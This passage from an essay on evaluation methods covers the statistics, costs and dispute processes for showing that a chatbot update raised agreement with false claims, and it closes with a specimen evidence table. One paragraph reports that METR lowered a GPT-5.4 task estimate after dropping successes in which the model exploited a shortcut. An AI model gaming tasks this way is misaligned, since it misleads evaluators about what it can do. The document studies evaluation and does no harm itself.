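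The safeguards can still interfere with a test. In most Claude applications, when the safeguards flag a question, Anthropic sends it to a different model: Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Developers who use the API have to set up this switching themselves. A study of medical questions could therefore mix answers from two models under one name, so the researcher should record which model answered each prompt.

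Outsiders also can't easily create a changed version of a commercial model to check whether their test would detect the change, as Kaplan did with smaller models. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. A researcher can still run this check on a model with downloadable weights, but its answers may vary more or less than the commercial model's.

### Savings that weaken the evidence

A researcher can save money by using a cheaper model from the same family to find confusing prompts or errors in the scoring software. GPT-6 Luna, for example, costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. But a rate measured on Luna is not evidence about Sol. Switching off reasoning to save tokens causes a similar problem, since Kaplan found a 30-point shift with reasoning off but almost none with it on.

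An unofficial reseller may not serve the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which about 46% of such endpoints failed a check of which model was answering. Honest providers can also differ. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers serving the same open-weight model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to how the providers compress and run the model. If a researcher tests the old version through one provider and the new version through another, the apparent shift could come from the change of provider. Using the developer's own service for both versions avoids this problem and costs about $2 for the short study.

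Replacing hand labels with a judge saves nearly all of the $170, but then nobody knows whether the judge makes similar errors on both versions. Hand-labeling a random 30 outputs from each version takes an hour and can at least expose a large difference. If even that is too much, the researcher can shorten the study and read every output, since a hundred prompts with reliable labels are usually better evidence than a thousand with unknown errors.

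### Letting the developer rerun the test

Sometimes the best use of a small budget is to make it easy for the developer to run a test. Suppose a researcher can read only 120 outputs, from 60 prompts given to both versions of a model. Eight answers flip toward agreement and two flip away, a shift of 10 percentage points. The exact p-value is 0.11, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

If the report includes the prompts, settings, scoring rule and source of the false claims, the developer can draw 1,000 new claims from the same source and measure the shift to within about 2.5 points. The 2,000 outputs needed would cost about $10 at OpenAI's public prices. The developer can also test older versions it no longer sells and check whether hidden instructions or filters caused the change. An outsider testing agents may manage only a few dozen runs, so a rerun by the developer is often the only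 realistic way to get a precise comparison.

The researcher then depends on the developer to run a good test and publish the result, and in both Claude cases Anthropic's first tests missed real faults. As a safeguard, the researcher can withhold half of the prompts from the developer. If the developer reports that it found nothing or has fixed the problem, the researcher can run the withheld half on the current version for less than a dollar to see whether the behavior is still there.

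## How strong must the evidence be before a developer has to act?

A researcher can fairly expect a developer to rerun a test only if the report gives good enough evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the researcher wants done. Reading a report takes minutes, and investigating it takes hours or days. Accepting that the flaw is real may mean retraining a model, and publishing it affects what the public believes about a product. The consequences of a mistake grow with each step, so the evidence should be stronger too.

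This section is about what would be fair, not what the law requires. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* leaves open how existing and emerging laws should treat a statistically significant result.

### Reading, investigating and accepting

Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, a user can submit a report with a single sample and the output the model should not have given. That is a reasonable standard for getting someone to read the report. If the report is about a tendency, the developer can reply that one output isn't enough and ask for a count of how often the behavior occurs.

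An investigation takes more work, mostly in reading the answers. Putting 400 fresh false claims to two versions of a chatbot costs about $4 at the OpenAI prices used earlier, but labeling the 800 answers at a minute each takes about 13 hours. The evidence should therefore make the shift plausible enough to justify that work, but it doesn't have to prove the shift, which is what the investigation is for.

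Before accepting that a reported flaw is real, a developer should have a result from fresh prompts, and someone should have checked the labels for both versions. A chatbot retrained because of a false report that it agrees too much might start contradicting users who are right. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a damning but mistaken report erodes trust in a system that works.

The strength of evidence required should also depend on the remedy, since adding a warning to a model's documentation takes less justification than withdrawing an update. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that whoever runs a reporting system should link specific patterns in the reports to specific actions, such as restoring an earlier version of the model. A developer could do the same for a measured tendency, for example by promising to withdraw an update if agreement with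 false claims rises by more than 5 points on a stated test. If the developer publishes the rule before any report arrives, it can't easily demand stronger evidence afterwards.

Researchers can publish without the developer's consent. In computer security they usually wait, so that attackers don't learn of a fault before the company repairs it. The researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal its training data, for example, gave OpenAI 90 days. A long wait makes less sense for excessive agreement, since attackers gain little from knowing about it. But a researcher who publishes before anyone has confirmed the shift should say that it is unconfirmed.

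### How many positive findings are true?

Suppose researchers suspect 1,000 shifts, of which 100 are real. If their studies have 80% power, they will detect 80 of the real ones. With a p-value threshold of 5%, they will also get false alarms on 45 of the 900 shifts that aren't real. Only 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true.

A threshold of 0.5% reduces the false alarms to between four and five, so about 95% of the positive findings are true. But detecting a 10-point shift with 80% power then takes about 240 prompts in the paired design instead of 140. With only 140 prompts, researchers would miss about half of the real shifts of that size.

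The result also depends on how many of the suspicions were right to begin with:

| Share of suspected shifts that are real | True findings at a 5% threshold | True findings at a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99% |

Nobody knows the real share for flaw reports. It is probably higher when researchers noticed a problem during ordinary use than when an automated search went through thousands of behaviors.

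Developers can get the same reliability by keeping the 5% threshold and rerunning the positive findings. If they test each of the 125 on 400 fresh prompts, nearly all of the 80 real shifts will pass again, along with about two of the 45 false ones, so about 97% of the confirmed findings will be true. The reruns produce 100,000 outputs to read. The stricter threshold would require 100 more prompts for each of the 1,000 original studies, or 200,000 more outputs, and outside researchers would have to read them all. Confirmation takes half the extra work because developers don't rerun the 875 studies that had no positive finding.

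The 64% is an average over all findings below the threshold, some of which are much stronger than others. In the 200-prompt comparison, 28 answers flipped toward agreement and 8 flipped away. That split is about 330 times as likely if three-quarters of flips go toward agreement as if half do. If one in ten such suspicions is real, this result raises the probability that this one is real from 10% to about 97%. For the smaller study of 60 prompts, with 8 flips toward agreement and 2 away, the ratio is 6.4 and the probability rises to about 42%. Its p-value was 0.11, so a developer with a strict 5% rule would have dismissed a report that had a good chance of being right.

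These calculations account only for chance. They assume that the researcher didn't search through other behaviors first and that the labels are right. GPT-4's apparent collapse in identifying prime numbers would have passed any threshold, however strict, even though the test was flawed because it included no composite numbers.

### How severity changes the balance

Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the net cost of ignoring a real shift. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the shift is real is above

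F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real shift would do 30 times as much harm as a wasted investigation, the developer should investigate any reported shift with more than about a 3% chance of being real. If withdrawing a good update would do as much harm as keeping a bad one, the developer should withdraw an update only when it is more than 50% likely to be bad. And if a false public accusation would do four times as much harm as staying silent about a real flaw, the accusation should be more than 80% likely to be true before anyone makes it. People will disagree about the size of these harms, but stating the estimates at least lets them see what they disagree about.

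The chatbot gave 1 dangerous answer in 2,000 conversations before an update and 8 in 2,000 after it. If a real problem would make such answers four times as common, this result is about 17 times as likely with a real problem as without one. Even if only one in 100 such suspicions is real, the result raises the probability of a real problem to about 15%. That is far too low to justify announcing that the update is dangerous. But the estimated increase is 3,500 dangerous answers per million conversations, and a 15% chance of that is easily worth having someone spend a day or two investigating.

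Small shifts in common behaviors can affect many answers but are hard to detect. A rise in agreement from 20% to 20.5% adds 5,000 agreements per million false claims. To detect it with 80% power, a paired study would need about 56,000 prompts if 18% of answers flip. No outsider can read that many answers. The developer is the only party with any chance of finding the shift, but it would struggle even with automatic scoring, because the scorer's error rates can easily differ between model versions by more than half a percentage point. It seems unreasonable to demand proof of such a small shift from an outside researcher, or to blame a developer for missing it.

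### What each side fears

Developers worry about the volume of work. At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues treated each of the 200 reports as a "mini-peer review". Confirming the 125 positive findings above would take one person about a year of reading. Some reports also need an expert, such as a clinician who can tell whether medical advice is dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if an organization can't judge reports about a use its model supports, it should consider prohibiting that use.

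They also recommend a reputation system that filters reports by the sender's past success, like the one at Bugcrowd, whose platform handled the event's submissions. This works because, as the table above shows, if half of an experienced reporter's suspicions are real, 94% of their findings at the 5% threshold will be true. But newcomers have no record, so a developer that relied on reputation alone would miss their good reports.

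People who regularly report flaws told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would discourage submissions. Academic researchers objected to a question about what caused the problem, since outsiders often can't know whether the training data or a hidden instruction was responsible. But the organizations that receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore has a few required fields and many optional ones, and requirements for statistical evidence could work the same way.

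Some security researchers also worried that near-identical reports would flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. But if five people independently measure the same rise in a tendency, their reports together are much better evidence than one alone, so a developer should combine the results instead of deleting four as duplicates.

Cattell and colleagues fear that developers will reject valid reports on "unverifiable statistical grounds". If an outside researcher reports 30% agreement and the developer replies that its internal data show nothing unusual, the researcher has little way to check. The developer may be right, since the researcher's prompts could be unrepresentative. But its reply is also a claim about a rate, so it should include the same details expected of the researcher: how many outputs were examined, which conversations they came from, what they were compared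 with, and how they were scored.

### Would an independent panel help?

Cattell and colleagues propose an appeals process for reports that a vendor rejects. The vendor first checks whether the samples support the report, and then whether the behavior conflicts with the model's stated purpose and limits. If the data are incomplete or flawed, the vendor can reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal a rejection to independent adjudicators, who may ask the vendor for the data behind it, including confidential data that the reporter isn't allowed to see. If those data don't justify the rejection, the adjudicators can recognize the flaw over the vendor's objection.

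This seems the right remedy for an unverifiable rejection, because it lets someone other than the vendor check it. It should also reduce weak rejections, since a vendor that expects an outsider to check its figures has a reason to get them right. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases directly, which would keep the panel's workload light.

The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. It gives no sample size or error rate that would settle a dispute, so the panel would need its own standard. It also depends on model documentation with definite promises. If the documentation says only that a chatbot "aims to be accurate", the panel has to decide for itself whether 30% agreement breaks that promise. The vendor and the adjudicator decide together what is too sensitive to show the reporter, so the reporter may lose an appeal without learning why. Someone also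 has to pay the panel, choose its members and make vendors cooperate. Cattell and colleagues suggest using panels already planned for outside audits, but a panel without the power to obtain the vendor's data could do little more than publish an opinion.

The idea also remains largely untested. Cattell and colleagues planned to have independent experts mediate disputes at DEF CON, and Longpre and colleagues later wrote that this happened. But McGregor and colleagues, who ran the reviews, describe a panel drawn from OLMo's developer and its safety partner. They write that volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but mention no rulings by an independent body.

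*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests some terms for a panel of outsiders who review a developer's confidential material. A written agreement should settle the panel's access in advance, so that the developer can't restrict it once a review turns up something worrying. The developer shouldn't have too much control over the reviewers' notes, and replacing reviewers regularly reduces the risk that they grow too close to the company.

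AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, addresses similar issues. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its conditions as adequate access to the model (at least the freedom to ask it open-ended questions), enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, also lists rules on conflicts of interest, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but they can't have unfavorable findings removed, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

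These are good rules for a panel, especially the last one, which would help a reporter who can't see the evidence. But neither summary of AEF-1 includes a number of outputs, a confidence level or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so an evaluator could meet all the conditions described and still test too few prompts. Someone with only ordinary paid API access can provide good evidence of a shift by running a careful 200-prompt comparison.

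### Who should carry the second stage?

The developer is usually in the best position to confirm a shift, because it has the old versions, the hidden instructions and the logs, but it also has an interest in finding nothing. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems, and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources it ran on had partial independence at most. A researcher who gives the developer the prompts and waits for its verdict is in much the same position.

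A fair division of work would have the researcher show that a shift is plausible and the developer confirm it or rule it out. The developer should publish its counts and its minimum detectable shift. If it puts 50 prompts to both versions, it has 80% power only for a shift of about 16 points, so finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a reported 10-point rise. The researcher should hold back some prompts to check the result. If the developer declines to run the test or release the figures, others should treat the researcher's estimate as the best available but unconfirmed.

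An outside organization could also check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which a third party confirms a developer's own evaluations. The Forum intends these assessments for critical safety capabilities and protections, so using them for everyday tendencies would extend them beyond that purpose.

Cattell and colleagues want software to verify reports automatically, save the samples and retest them periodically, because an old flaw can return in a later version. To retest a tendency, the software would have to draw new prompts from the same source instead of rerunning the ones that failed. They also suggest adding reported samples to the vendor's training data, but the model might then do well on those samples without improving in general. SecureBio guards against a similar problem by keeping some tasks entirely private and checking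 whether models do worse on them.

The researcher should do more of the confirmation when it takes little time and money for both sides, for example when both versions are still available and the answers are short. A developer can reasonably ask someone who has tested 60 prompts to test another 140, but it would be unreasonable to ask for 200 long agent runs that cost hundreds of dollars and take weeks to read.

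### A specimen evidence statement

Existing guidance covers parts of what such a report should contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim, the tasks, the exact system they tested, its settings and budget, and how they checked that the result was valid. One of its examples shows how much validity checks can matter. The independent evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, likewise recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to interpret a result and, where feasible, replicate it.

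But OpenAI's playbook says in a footnote that it doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate claims about a model's propensities, and a report of a shifted rate makes that kind of claim. The proposed statement below combines these lists with the statistical methods described earlier. No reporting channel has adopted it as a standard, and the chatbot and results in it are invented.

| Item | Specimen entry | Needed for |
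|---|---|---|
| Claim | After the June update, the chatbot agrees with users' false claims more often. | First report |
| Prompt population | 200 claims drawn at random from a published list of popular misconceptions, each on a different topic. The user states the claim as fact. | First report |
| Model and dates | Chatbot 4.1 and Chatbot 4.2, dated versions, through the developer's API. Both tested on June 12. | First report |
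| Counts, all outputs included | 4.1 agreed in 40 of 200 and 4.2 in 60 of 200. 28 answers flipped toward agreement and 8 away. No outputs discarded; 3 refusals counted as not agreeing. | First report |
| Search history | 40 behaviors tried earlier, with 50 prompts each. This test was fixed in writing and run once, on new claims. | First report (one sentence); confirmation (results for the other 39) |
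| Settings | Default temperature, reasoning on at the default level, no system prompt, no tools, one run per prompt. Any hidden filters unknown. | Confirmation |
| Interval | A rise of 10 points (95% interval 4.3 to 15.7), from 20% to 30%. Exact McNemar p = 0.0012. | Confirmation |
| Baseline | The previous version, given the same prompts on the same day. Run a second time, it agreed in 41 of 200. | First report (which baseline); confirmation (the repeat run) |
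| Scoring check | Two people labeled all 400 outputs without knowing the version and disagreed on 14. A third person decided those. Under a stricter definition the rise was 9 points. | Confirmation |
| Files | All prompts, outputs and labels, the scoring rule and the analysis code. Another 200 claims withheld to test any fix. | Confirmation |

The entries for a first report fit in a short paragraph, and most researchers will already have the information. The developer can use them to calculate a rough interval. A researcher who has counted only a dozen outputs can still fill them in honestly, and the developer can decide from the severity whether to look further. The remaining items take more work, and whoever runs the confirmation should provide them. A developer that runs the confirmation itself should fill in the same table.

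Given everything in the table, the developer has good reason to accept that agreement rose. If it had promised to withdraw any update that raised agreement by more than 5 points, it could fairly ask for a larger test first, because the interval starts at 4.3 points. If the rates stayed the same, a test of 400 new prompts would give an interval of about 6 to 14 points.
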